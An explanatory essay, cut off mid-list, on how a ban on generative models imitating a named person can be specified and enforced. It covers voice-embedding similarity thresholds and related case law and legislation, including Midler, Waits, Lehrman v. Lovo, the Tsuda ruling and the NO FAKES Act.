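# Specifying and Enforcing a Ban on Imitating a Particular Person in Generative Models

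## What a ban on imitating a person has to specify

An imitation constraint is a rule that a generative AI system must not produce output imitating a named person, called the protected person, without permission. Legislatures enact such rules, performers' unions negotiate them with studios, and companies that run generative systems can adopt them at an individual's request. The rule may concern a voice, a face, a name or a personal style. Both the law and the methods for measuring imitation are most developed for voice.

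Suppose Nora, a voice actor who narrates audiobooks and plays video game characters, asks a company that sells speech synthesis never to imitate her. The company agrees, as it already has for 1,000 other people. Its engineers now have to turn "do not imitate Nora" into a rule that software can apply to every request and that someone outside the company can check.

Her sentence leaves six things open: which of her attributes it covers, who has to recognise her, how close an imitation can be, which uses remain allowed, whether anyone's intent matters, and where in the system the company applies the rule.

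### The six open choices

Nora presumably wants the ban to cover her voice, but it could also cover her face, her name and the way she delivers a line. In the United States, the right of publicity gives people control over commercial use of their identity. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024) cites a count of 35 states that recognised this right in some form as of 2020. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) counts eight states that have also passed laws on digital replicas, the statutory term for realistic computer-generated voices or likenesses of identifiable people. State laws usually cover name, likeness, voice and signature, and some add gestures and mannerisms. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommended a narrower federal law that would cover only replicas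 so realistic that people struggle to tell them from the real thing, and would exclude artistic style.

Even "her voice" is ambiguous for a voice actor like Nora. Kato (2026) argues in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, a study of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, that protecting an actor means protecting all of her performed voices, including narration, dialogue and characters. A rule limited to Nora's natural speaking voice would be easier to apply, but it wouldn't cover the voice she uses for a villain in a game, which may be the one someone wants to copy.

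A ban also has to specify who judges resemblance. If human listeners do, it has to say which ones, because familiarity changes what people hear. Kato describes an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues in which 798 regular viewers of a VTuber, a streamer who performs through an animated character, judged whether two acted voices belonged to the same person. When one voice was the streamer's, 56% accepted a different speaker as the same person. When they knew neither voice, they did worse than guessing. The experiment used a single target voice and one trial per condition, so the figures are rough, but they make it hard to treat "listeners would recognise her" as a fixed test. Nora's colleagues would recognise her at once, but many people who have heard twenty hours of her narration could not name her. States disagree on whether that obscurity matters. Some protect only people whose identity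 has commercial value, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The Copyright Office would cover everyone.

How close is too close comes down to a number, and the number depends on how the company measures resemblance.

A ban has to specify whose permission counts, which uses it covers, and which uses need none. Nora may license her voice for an audiobook next year, perhaps through this same company. The 2023 agreement between the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the film studios requires consent to rest on a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use, so consent to one project does not carry over to the next. Permission can also come from the wrong person. Kato describes a company that clones one actor with her full consent and produces a voice that happens to resemble another actor, who consented to nothing. Some uses, such as satire or news reporting, may need no permission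 at all. The Copyright Office preferred that courts balance free speech concerns case by case, and advised against a list of categorical exemptions. A judge can apply that approach, but it is difficult to see how a filter that runs on every request could.

Intent matters most when a resemblance is accidental. Suppose a customer uploads a recording of her own voice, and she happens to sound like Nora. Her voice is a sound-alike, a human or synthetic voice that listeners may take for another person's. If resemblance alone breaks the rule, the company has to stop her from using her own voice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* about their method for making a speech model stop copying chosen speakers. The Copyright Office would avoid this problem by imposing liability only on those who actually know that a replica depicts a particular person and that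 she did not authorise it.

Finally, the company can refuse requests that mention Nora, compare uploaded recordings with hers, alter the model, or check the finished audio before releasing it. It loses some of these options once the model leaves its servers. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) describe a voice-cloning model that generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone. Their company, Zyphra, has published the weights and training code. When a copy runs on somebody's phone, the developer sees neither the requests nor the output. Only changes made to the model before release stay in the copy, and a user who has the training code can train it further.

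### The rule as a condition

Put together, the choices give a condition that an output either meets or does not. An output x violates the constraint for a protected person p when all three of these hold:

- s(x, p) ≥ τ
- p has not permitted this use of x
- no exception covers this use of x

Here s is a score for how closely x resembles p, and τ is the threshold at or above which the system treats an output as a match. The score depends on which attribute is compared and who or what judges the similarity. A score for voices ignores faces, and a panel of Nora's fans will produce different scores from software. A fault standard adds a fourth line for a mental element, such as that the user meant to imitate p or knew that the output did.

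Software can handle some of these lines much better than others. It can compute the score from the audio alone, and it can look up permission if the company keeps a register of licences and Nora keeps it current. Exceptions mostly depend on facts outside the file, since the same thirty seconds of audio may be parody on a comedy site and fraud in a phone call. The mental element depends on a person's state of mind, and the company has at most indirect evidence of that, such as a prompt that contains Nora's name.

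The company also has to run the test 1,001 times for every output, once for Nora and once for each of the others. Each added name raises the chance that a voice that imitates nobody will happen to resemble someone on the list.

### How a speech model copies a voice

Zero-shot text-to-speech copies a voice from a few seconds of audio without retraining the model. *ZipVoice* (2025) defines the task as speaking a text supplied by the user while mimicking the speaker characteristics of a reference recording. Kim and colleagues say leading systems need three seconds of audio.

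The recording can reach the model in two forms, and ZONOS3-Mini accepts both. In the first, a codec (a program that compresses audio) turns the recording into a string of codes. ZONOS3-Mini's codec produces ten codes per frame and 15 frames per second, so a ten-second clip becomes 1,500 codes. The model receives these codes followed by the text and generates new codes in the same voice, which a decoder turns into sound. Such codes carry the speaker's rhythm and the sound of the room as well as her identity. In the second, a separate network reduces the recording to 192 numbers, and the model receives only those.

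Neither form requires Nora's name or any recording of her in the training data. Kim and colleagues trained a speech model from scratch without ten of the speakers, then gave it clips of those ten as reference recordings. The similarity between clip and clone was 0.687, compared with 0.708 for a model that had trained on them. Deleting Nora's audiobooks from the training set would therefore do almost nothing to protect her from imitation.

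### Measuring resemblance

The 192 numbers are an example of a speaker embedding: a list of numbers, computed from a recording, that places similar voices close together. An encoder, a neural network that engineers train to tell speakers apart, does the computing. To compare two recordings, a system computes an embedding for each and usually takes the cosine of the angle between them, by a formula that *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on protecting recordings against voice cloning, sets out:

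s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two embeddings' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the embeddings' lengths, where an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose Nora's embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the company's system produces three outputs whose embeddings also have length 5.

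| Output | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faithful clone of Nora | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / 25 | 0.96 |
| A crude clone of Nora | (5, 0) | (15 + 0) / 25 | 0.60 |
| A customer's own voice, which resembles Nora's | (0, 5) | (0 + 20) / 25 | 0.80 |

The score depends only on the direction of the embeddings, so doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) leaves it at 0.96. Researchers often rescale every embedding to length one before comparing them, as *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) does.

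With the threshold at 0.7, the system catches the faithful clone but also flags the customer, a false match (an output flagged as imitating someone it does not imitate). It passes the crude clone, a missed match (an imitation that scores below the threshold). Raising the threshold to 0.9 clears the customer but still passes the crude clone, while lowering it to 0.55 catches the crude clone but still flags the customer. No threshold gets all three right, because the innocent voice scores higher than one of the imitations. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but Kato describes the same problem for voice actors, where the choice of threshold trades wrongly accusing bystanders against leaving victims unprotected. *Enkidu* follows a common convention and sets the threshold where the two error rates are equal. This is convenient for comparing systems but ignores which mistake does more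 harm.

A similarity threshold is also meaningless unless the rule specifies the encoder. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) compared one system's clones with their reference recordings using three encoders, which gave average scores of 0.944, 0.866 and 0.766. A threshold of 0.8 would prohibit the average clone under the first two encoders but allow it under the third.

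A clone can also score higher for similarity to a person's voice than a genuine recording of that person. Clark and colleagues multiply the cosine by 100 and report an average of 81.2 for their clones, against 73.8 for two real recordings of the same speaker. They had used the same scoring model to reward ZONOS3-Mini late in its training, which probably helped, but the clones already scored 79.8 before that stage. The clones led only on clean read speech. On recordings made in everyday conditions, real pairs scored 79.3 and clones 77.3. A clone copies one particular recording, and a recording of Nora made on another day in another room may resemble it less than the clone does. Kato found the opposite problem with other synthesisers, where many clones scored below a threshold set on real speech.

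### Images and text

A zero-shot voice system needs a recording of Nora to imitate her voice, but an image model can sometimes produce a person's face from just a name in the prompt. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave four image models the names of 1,269 public figures, along with made-up variants such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster, and used the cosine similarity of face embeddings to compare the results with real photographs. The models often drew the real face for well-known names and invented a plausible stranger for unfamiliar ones. Fame correlated moderately with resemblance (between 0.36 and 0.53, depending on the model), and the method could barely distinguish the least famous tenth of the names from made-up ones. Resemblance also varied by model. For the actress Casey Wilson, two versions of Stable Diffusion XL scored above 0.37 and two versions of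 Flux scored below 0.07. Blocking a film star's name in an image model therefore removes an easy way to generate her face. Nora's name probably doesn't produce any particular face, so someone who wanted hers would more likely upload a photograph.

Text models are weaker at copying an ordinary person's manner. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six language models a writing sample from each of 100 Amazon reviewers and asked for new text in the same style. They counted an imitation as successful if its cosine distance from the sample (one minus the cosine similarity) was below 0.2648, the threshold that best separated pairs of human texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. Most of the models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro did best, largely by reusing sentences and phrases from the sample. The models date from January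 2026 and the prompts were deliberately simple, so newer models or more effort may produce better imitations.

A text product can use a person's name without imitating their style. The writing assistant Grammarly offered an "Expert Review" feature that attached the names of real writers to editing suggestions without their consent. One of them was the journalist Julia Angwin. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes her describing a sentence that appeared under her name as clunky and "weirdly unspecific". She sued the company in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). The company withdrew the feature and says the claims have no merit. A threshold on writing style would probably have let that sentence through because it did not sound like Angwin, so stopping it would have required a rule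 that also covered her name.

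## Court tests for sound-alike voices

Courts had to decide how closely one person may imitate another's voice decades before software could copy voices. California's test comes from two lawsuits over 1980s commercials that used human impersonators. Under this test, an advertiser is liable for deliberately imitating a distinctive and widely known voice for a commercial purpose. Courts in New York and Tokyo have since heard cases about AI voice clones, and neither applied quite the same test as California.

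### Two singers who refused to do commercials

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, built a series of television commercials around popular songs of the 1970s. It tried to hire the original singers and used sound-alikes when it couldn't. One of the songs was "Do You Want To Dance", which Bette Midler had recorded early in her career.

According to Judge Noonan's opinion in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Ford's advertising agency phoned Bette Midler's manager, who refused as soon as he heard that the call was about a commercial. The agency then approached Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, played her Midler's record and told her to match it as closely as she could. After the broadcast, several people told Midler that the commercial sounded exactly like her record. Hedwig's friends told her they had thought the singer was Midler, and a personal manager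 in the entertainment business swore that he had thought so too. The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture, so only the voice was in dispute.

The trial judge likened the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no law against imitating a voice, and ruled for them without a trial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed, though it found that California's publicity statute did not help Midler. The statute gives damages to people when someone uses their "name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness". The court read "voice" to mean the person's actual voice, and the commercial used Hedwig's. It read "likeness" to mean a visual image.

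But the statute describes its remedies as cumulative, which left room for the common law that judges develop case by case. The Ninth Circuit had already applied California's common law to a cigarette commercial that showed a racing driver's car. Nobody could make out the driver's face, but some viewers recognised the car and correctly inferred that he was in it. Noonan reasoned that the common law protects the attributes by which people identify someone, and that a voice is more personal than a car's markings. The agency had shown that the voice had value by asking Midler to sing and then telling a substitute to imitate her.

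The court limited its rule to cases where someone deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. It declined to hold that every vocal imitation in advertising is unlawful. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that a jury awarded Midler $400,000 in October 1989.

Tom Waits, a singer with a raspy, gravelly voice, also refused to do commercials and had said so in interviews. In 1988 the agency Tracy-Locke wrote a radio commercial for Doritos that echoed the wordplay of his song "Step Right Up". Judge Boochever (1992), in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.*, describes how the agency first tried a respected professional with a deep, bluesy voice, but executives disliked the result. It then auditioned singers with gravelly voices, including Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting a Waits imitation with his band. The commercial's musical director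 warned Carter that he probably sounded too much like Waits to get the job.

Carter got the job anyway, and at the recording session the executive producer asked him to tone the imitation down. Neither Frito-Lay nor the creative team liked the result. As a precaution, the producer also recorded another singer. Frito-Lay listened to both versions, was warned of the legal risk, and chose Carter's. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both awards.

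### How the Waits court defined the elements

*Midler* named the elements of the test without defining them. Frito-Lay and its advertising agency challenged the trial judge's jury instructions, so the appeals court had to explain the elements further.

The jury heard that a voice was distinctive if it was "distinguishable from the voices of other singers" and had qualities that identified it with a particular singer. The defendants' experts objected that this confused distinctiveness with identifiability. They said that whether listeners can identify a voice depends on whom they expect to hear, and that a similar style makes recognition easier. The defendants added that somebody can identify anyone's voice. The court replied that the distinction between the two had no basis in law, and that jurors could decide by listening to recordings, weighing the expert evidence and using common sense.

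A voice counted as widely known if a large number of people across a relatively large area knew it. The defendants had wanted to exclude singers whom only their own fans recognise. Boochever rejected this because it would exclude many popular singers who are not superstars, and because the size of the damages can reflect how famous a singer is.

The auditions made deliberate imitation harder to dispute, so the defendants admitted copying Waits's style but denied copying his voice. They asked the judge to instruct the jury that style is how a singer delivers a song, including mood, phrasing, timing and loudness, and that anyone may sing in anyone else's style. The judge refused, and the appeals court found no error. The jury instructions on this claim mentioned only voice, and Waits's lawyer had agreed in his closing argument that the law did not protect style.

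The court also relied on another instruction, which allowed jurors to find for Waits only if they concluded that people familiar with his voice had heard the commercial and believed he was performing. It was not enough that the singer reminded them of Waits or sounded like him. Boochever observed in a footnote that this instruction effectively added a new element, actual confusion, and he left open whether the law requires it.

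So anyone may copy a style, but the court never defined the boundary between voice and style. Jurors had to separate Carter's rasp from his phrasing by ear. A speech model that works from a reference recording can copy both at once.

The last element, commercial purpose, was not in dispute, since both cases concerned advertisements.

### Confusion about endorsement

Waits also won a claim of false endorsement. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, prohibits using a name, symbol or device in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether someone sponsors or approves a product. The Ninth Circuit held that an imitation of an entertainer's distinctive voice can count as such a device.

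The jury had to decide whether ordinary consumers would be confused about whether Waits sang in the commercial and whether he endorsed the chips. It could consider his style as well as his voice. The advertisers' intent was one of several factors, so a plaintiff could in principle win without proving it. Many witnesses testified that they had thought Waits was singing, and the commercial targeted men aged 18 to 35 who listened to the radio, an audience that overlapped with his. The jury awarded $100,000 on this claim, but the appeals court struck out that award because it duplicated part of the other one.

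A disclaimer can weaken a false endorsement claim without weakening a claim under *Midler*. Suppose a company clones Nora's voice for a car commercial that opens with "This voice is synthetic, and the actor it resembles has no connection with us." Few listeners would think that Nora endorses the car, but the company would still have deliberately copied her voice to sell something, which is what *Midler* prohibits. The disclaimer might defeat the *Midler* claim too if a court required listeners to believe they are hearing the real person, as the trial judge did in *Waits*.

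### Voice clones in New York

Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. By their account, the anonymous buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells text-to-speech subscriptions, and had promised to use the recordings only internally. Lehrman and Sage later heard a podcast whose synthetic narrator sounded identical to Lehrman. They found that Lovo was offering subscribers clones of both their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

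In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, Lovo asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. Judge Oetken (2025) therefore had to assume that the actors' allegations were true and decide which of them described violations of the law.

| Claim | What Lovo allegedly did | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark | Sold clones of the actors' voices | Dismissed |
| Copyright: direct copying | Played part of Sage's own recording in promotional material | Went ahead |
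| Copyright: training | Trained its model on the actors' recordings | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
| Copyright: output | Generated new speech in the cloned voices, or let subscribers do so | Dismissed |
| New York publicity law | Used the actors' voices commercially without written consent | Went ahead |

Claims for breach of contract also went ahead, as did a consumer protection claim over Lovo's promise that subscribers would get full commercial rights.

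Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work as a trademark, even if its owner isn't a celebrity. But a trademark identifies where a product comes from, and these actors' voices were the product. He relied on an earlier case about a baseball calendar that included photographs of Babe Ruth. Ruth was easy to recognise, but the photographs were part of the calendar's content and didn't indicate who had produced it.

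Oetken also imagined a new voice actor who happens to sound very like Lehrman or Sage. Trademark law requires neither knowledge nor intent, so under the actors' theory, they could sue the newcomer for sounding like them. He thought the celebrity cases were different because the defendants there were trading on a famous person's identity, as Woody Allen's lookalike did, and didn't just happen to resemble someone in the same profession. The newcomer is in the same position as the customer who sounds like Nora.

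The copyright claims over output failed under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act. The owner of a sound recording controls copies that capture its actual sounds and remixes that rearrange or alter them. The owner has no claim against a separate recording that consists entirely of "an independent fixation of other sounds", however closely those sounds imitate the original. A tribute band can therefore record a song note for note without infringing the copyright in the original recording, though it may need a licence for the song. Oetken applied the same rule to Lovo's model, which produced new sentences in Sage's voice. Nobody alleged that it had reproduced one of her recordings exactly.

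Copyright would be a poor basis for Nora's ban. A clone that reads a new script copies none of the actual sounds in her audiobooks, and publishers may own those recordings. The rule does not bar a claim about training a model on recordings. Oetken dismissed the training claim because the complaint did not explain what training involves, and he thought the actors might easily fix that. He did not decide whether training on the recordings would be fair use.

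New York's publicity law suited the actors much better. Sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law require only that someone used a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice in New York, for advertising or trade, without written consent. The voice does not have to be distinctive or widely known, and the plaintiff does not have to prove deliberate imitation.

Lovo argued that "voice" did not include digital copies of living people, since the legislature had written a separate section on digital replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait" if people can recognise the person in it, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. As evidence that people could recognise the actors, he cited statements from industry professionals and Lovo's own marketing, which called its clones "practically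 indistinguishable" from real voices. The false names did not change his conclusion. The evidence was enough at this stage, but it would face a harder test at trial.

The California and New York statutes both protect a person's "voice", but the Ninth Circuit read California's to exclude an imitation and Oetken read New York's to include one. The facts may explain much of the difference. Hedwig was a real singer who used her own voice in the commercial, while Kyle Snow's only voice was the one Lovo had taken from Lehrman's recordings. A clone of somebody who merely sounds like the plaintiff is a harder case, and a version of that issue came up in Tokyo.

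### The Tsuda ruling

Kenjiro Tsuda, a Japanese voice actor known for his deep baritone, sued TikTok's operator over an anonymous account. The account had posted at least 188 videos of ghost stories and conspiracy theories, narrated by an AI voice that closely resembled his. It made 500,000 to 750,000 yen a month, according to the Korean news report *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다* (박, 2026).

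According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *日本法院首次确认声音受法律保护，“AI声优”涉及侵犯形象权* (2026), which relays an AFP report, TikTok argued that the narrator had an ordinary male voice and denied that it resembled Tsuda's. The defence also claimed, 박 reports, that the poster had trained the AI on a friend's voice. If the friend existed and consented, this was the situation Kato describes, in which an authorised clone happens to resemble someone else.

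On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court ruled that publicity rights can protect a voice, the first such decision in Japan. It reasoned that a voice symbolises an individual's personality just as a portrait does. According to the Japanese culture site KAI-YOU's *声優 津田健次郎の生成AI訴訟、東京地裁が棄却 一方で「声もパブリシティ権の保護対象」と認める* (2026), the voice must also have the power to attract customers. Kenjiro Tsuda, the voice actor who brought the case, still lost because he had asked the court to order the deletion of videos that were already gone.

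Reports differ on whether the court also found that the account had infringed Tsuda's own rights. IT之家 reports that it did, and that the court partly accepted his case. KAI-YOU describes only a general principle and a dismissed claim. *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026), an Associated Press report, is the most useful account because it quotes a court document. In that document, the presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, describes unauthorised use "with an obvious intention" to exploit the commercial appeal of Tsuda's voice as an infringement of publicity rights.

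This wording suggests that the court regarded Tsuda's voice as protected and thought such use would infringe his rights. It is weaker evidence that the court rejected the story about the friend or found the two voices sufficiently alike. The court could dismiss the claim without deciding either question, and none of these reports explains how it compared the voices. Tsuda's lawyers submitted an audio analysis, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Kenjiro Tsuda Sues TikTok Japan Over Alleged AI Voice Cloning*, but it is unclear what the judges concluded from it.

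The ruling concerned a platform that hosted videos, and Nora's company is in a different position because it generates the audio. A month earlier, a Japanese government advisory body issued guidance that covers such companies. 박 reports that the guidance treats actors' voices as protected in the same way as portraits, and that developers and providers of generative AI may share liability, depending on the extent of the infringement.

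### Using the elements as a specification

If Nora's company tried to copy the California test into its own rule, it would have to turn each element into something software or a reviewer could check.

Requiring a voice to be "widely known" would exclude most of the people who might ask for protection. A teacher whose pupils clone her voice has no claim under *Midler*, however exact the copy. Nora is a borderline case. Thousands of people may know her voice from audiobooks, but the instruction in *Waits* was written for professional singers and gives no minimum number of listeners or size of area. The company can drop this element, since it has agreed to protect everyone on its list, famous or not. But resemblance is weaker evidence of imitation when the person isn't famous. Many people want to copy stars, so a synthetic voice that resembles a star's is plausibly an imitation, while a resemblance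 to an unknown teacher's voice is much more likely to be a coincidence.

Calling a voice "distinctive" is a claim that it is rare, and rarity directly affects that risk. If one adult in 10,000 could pass for Nora, a service with a million customers has about 100 who sound like her. If one in 100 could, it has about 10,000, and a filter that blocks every match would be unusable. TikTok's "ordinary male voice" and Tsuda's claim to a distinctive baritone are in dispute over how common such a voice is. Anyone could test these claims by comparing the narrator and Tsuda with a large sample of other men. Neither Ninth Circuit opinion mentions such a comparison, or any estimate of how many other singers sound like Midler or Waits. The jury in *Waits* heard recordings and experts and then used its common sense. A court can accept that method for one famous singer, but a company cannot repeat it for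 1,001 people.

Deliberate imitation was easy to prove when it required other people's help. The advertisers left behind phone calls, auditions and a singer who could testify about his instructions. A customer who clones Nora's voice leaves an uploaded recording, which is strong evidence if it is hers, and perhaps a prompt with her name in it. But a customer could instead generate fifty voices from a description such as "warm, low, slightly hoarse woman" and keep the one closest to Nora's, which is roughly how Tracy-Locke found Carter. The company's logs would show fifty innocent-looking requests but might not record the choice, which the customer could make on a laptop after downloading all the voices.

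Commercial purpose, like the exceptions, mostly depends on facts outside the audio file. It was clear in Lovo's case only because Lovo itself was selling the cloned voices. Requiring a commercial purpose also leaves out serious harms. Nora might object more to a fake voicemail to her mother than to an advertisement, but only the advertisement clearly meets the test. A ban on all imitation can drop this requirement and rely on its exceptions instead.

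After dropping the requirements of fame and commercial purpose, the company still has to decide how similar to Nora's voice an output must be to count as an imitation. None of the four elements sets that threshold. The trial judge's extra instruction in *Waits* comes closest, and the company could turn it into an experiment by playing the output to people who know Nora's voice, asking them who is speaking, and counting how many name her. It would have to choose the listeners and the share of them who must name her, because the instruction specifies neither.

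The company would also have to choose what the voice says. Midler's listeners heard a song she had recorded, in a version made to match her record, and Waits's heard a commercial modelled on one of his songs. In both cases the material may have led people to expect the singer they thought they heard. The defence experts in *Waits* argued something close to this. The court was entitled to find their argument legally irrelevant, but Hayashi's experiment with a streamer's regular viewers suggests that familiar listeners do make such mistakes. The company should therefore have the synthetic voice read something unconnected to Nora, and mix in recordings of real people who sound like her to see how often the same listeners mistake those people for her.

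## Statutory definitions of a digital replica and the uses they permit

Since *Waits*, in which jurors judged resemblance by ear, legislatures have tried to define it in writing. One detailed attempt is the U.S. Senate bill *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which would give every person a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the original text with its own version and approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). The bill has not become law, and Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

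### The definition, phrase by phrase

The committee's version defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. That person must either not have performed in the recording or have given a performance whose "fundamental character" someone has since materially altered.

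"Computer-generated" leaves out human impersonators such as Ula Hedwig and Stephen Carter, so Midler and Waits would still have needed the older law.

A replica must be "newly created", so replaying one of Nora's audiobooks does not create one. The bill also excludes sampling, remixing and remastering that the copyright holder has authorised, and that holder may be Nora's publisher. Edits are harder to classify. Suppose Nora said in an hour-long interview, "I would never work with them again", and someone uses a clone to replace "never" with "happily". Only one word is synthetic, but the sentence now means the opposite. A filter that measured the synthetic share would miss this edit. The bill does not specify whether a change to the "fundamental character" of a performance depends on how much of it is synthetic or on how the edit changes its meaning.

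"Highly realistic" could mean that a voice sounds human, or that it sounds like a genuine recording of Nora. Her mother might recognise a tinny, robotic clone without mistaking it for a recording, so the clone would be identifiable but perhaps not realistic enough to count as a digital replica. For most subscribers, Lovo's Kyle Snow voice was realistic but not identifiable, because it sounded convincingly human but they did not know it was Paul Lehrman's.

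A company that followed the bill would therefore need two measurements where the condition set out earlier had one:

- r(x) ≥ ρ
- s(x, p) ≥ τ

The function r scores how realistic the output x is, and ρ is the lowest score that counts as highly realistic. The second line is unchanged. The bill does not specify ρ or τ.

### Who has to recognise the person

The bill also does not specify who must find the voice "readily identifiable". Suppose Nora's company plays a clone of her voice to three groups of 100 people and asks who is speaking. Ninety-five of her colleagues name her, compared with 40 people who have listened to her audiobooks and no one in a group of randomly chosen adults. Whether the clone is a digital replica depends on which group the bill means. These numbers are invented, but any working narrator's results would probably follow the same order.

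One reason not to use random adults as the judges is that the bill protects any human being, living or dead. Hardly any member of the public could name a schoolteacher from her voice, so if the general public had to do the identifying, most people would have a right they could never use. People who already know the voice are more plausible judges, but in Hayashi's experiment such listeners often accepted a stranger's voice as the streamer's.

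It is also unclear whether a court would let those listeners rely on a caption or only on the sound. A caption with Nora's name would lead almost anyone to identify the speaker as Nora, including people who had never heard her. Software that checks the audio before release will not have access to the caption.

Two New York laws specify who should judge the resemblance, but they set different tests. Under the 2020 law on dead performers, as first enacted, the test was whether a reasonable observer would believe that the performance was by the person portrayed and by nobody else. Under a 2024 law on performers' contracts, the test is whether a layperson could readily distinguish the simulation from the authentic voice. The second test works better for obscure people, because a layperson can compare two recordings without having heard of Nora. But it would also produce more false matches, since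 a layperson may be unable to distinguish Nora from a customer who sounds like her.

In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court took a middle course when it ruled for a voice actor whose recordings had ended up in a text-to-speech product. It held that an AI voice is identifiable if either the general public or the public in the relevant field can connect it with the person. For Nora, the relevant field would presumably include regular audiobook listeners.

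### Who and what the laws cover

The NO FAKES Act overlaps with several state laws already in force. Its committee version would preserve claims about digital replicas under state law as it existed on 2 January 2025, so companies would have to comply with both federal and state law. Denmark is considering its own law.

| Law | Who is covered | Living or dead | Must the person be famous? | Attributes | Must the use be commercial? |
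|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | Everyone | Both, for 10 to 70 years after death | No, with one exception | Voice, visual likeness | No |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act (2024) | Everyone | Both, for at least 10 years after death | No | Name, photograph, voice, likeness | Not for voice or likeness |
| California, law on dead personalities (2024 amendment) | People whose identity had commercial value when they died | Dead, for 70 years | Commercial value required | Voice, likeness | No, covers films and recordings |
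| New York, Civil Rights Law sections 50 and 51 | Everyone | Living | No | Name, portrait, picture, voice | Yes, advertising or trade |
| Denmark (bill) | Everyone | Both, in a 2025 draft | No | Appearance, voice, artists' performances | No |

Tennessee's law does not use the term "digital replica". It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated. On its face, that includes a human impersonation, so Hedwig's recording might be covered in Tennessee even though the federal bill would not cover it. California's definition of a digital replica is almost the same as the federal one but omits "newly created".

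Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the country's bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill would prohibit sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent, and would give artists additional protection for their performances. A July 2025 draft published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, already contained a separate clause on realistic imitations of an artistic performance. That clause could matter to Nora, whose living depends on both her voice and how she performs a line.

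Fame matters in the federal bill only when a resemblance is accidental. Nobody is liable for publishing a replica if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person either lacks public recognition or has a voice without commercial value. The schoolteacher meets both alternatives, so a company that accidentally generated her voice would not be liable. Kenjiro Tsuda would meet neither. Nora's voice has commercial value because she sells it, but the limitation would still apply if she lacks public recognition. It therefore helps a company least when the person is famous, although the company could still argue separately that it did not know about the resemblance.

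The federal bill covers only displaying, distributing or otherwise making a replica available to the public, whether or not the purpose is commercial. It probably does not cover the fake voicemail to Nora's mother, because only one person receives the message. To protect Nora from private messages, her company would have to add them to its own rule.

### What counts as permission

For a living adult, the U.S. Senate bill recognises a licence only if it meets four conditions:

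- It is in writing.
- The person has signed it.
- It lasts no more than ten years.
- It includes a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.

The original text would have accepted an authorised representative's signature. The committee removed that option for living adults, so Nora's agent could not license her voice. A licence for someone under 18 requires court approval, lasts at most five years and ends when they turn 18. None of these conditions applies to a licence governed by a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas, so the SAG-AFTRA agreement with the film studios would keep its own rules.

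The company could store most of this in a register, with a scan of the signed licence and its start and end dates. The description of uses is harder to check. "Narration of the 2027 audiobook edition" clearly excludes a car commercial, but "promotional use in any medium" might include one, and the bill does not explain whether a phrase that broad is "reasonably specific". California's 2024 law on performers' contracts makes a replica clause unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses, allows the replica to replace work the person would otherwise have done herself, and was agreed without a lawyer or a union representing her. A vague clause can therefore be enforceable if Nora had a lawyer.

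The register must also include the date the company made each recording, because the federal bill allows authorised recordings to stay in use after a licence expires, on the licence's original terms. If Nora's licence ends on 30 June, the company may keep selling a chapter it generated on 29 June, but it would need a new licence for an identical chapter generated on 1 July.

### The permitted uses

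The bill lists five kinds of use that need no permission:

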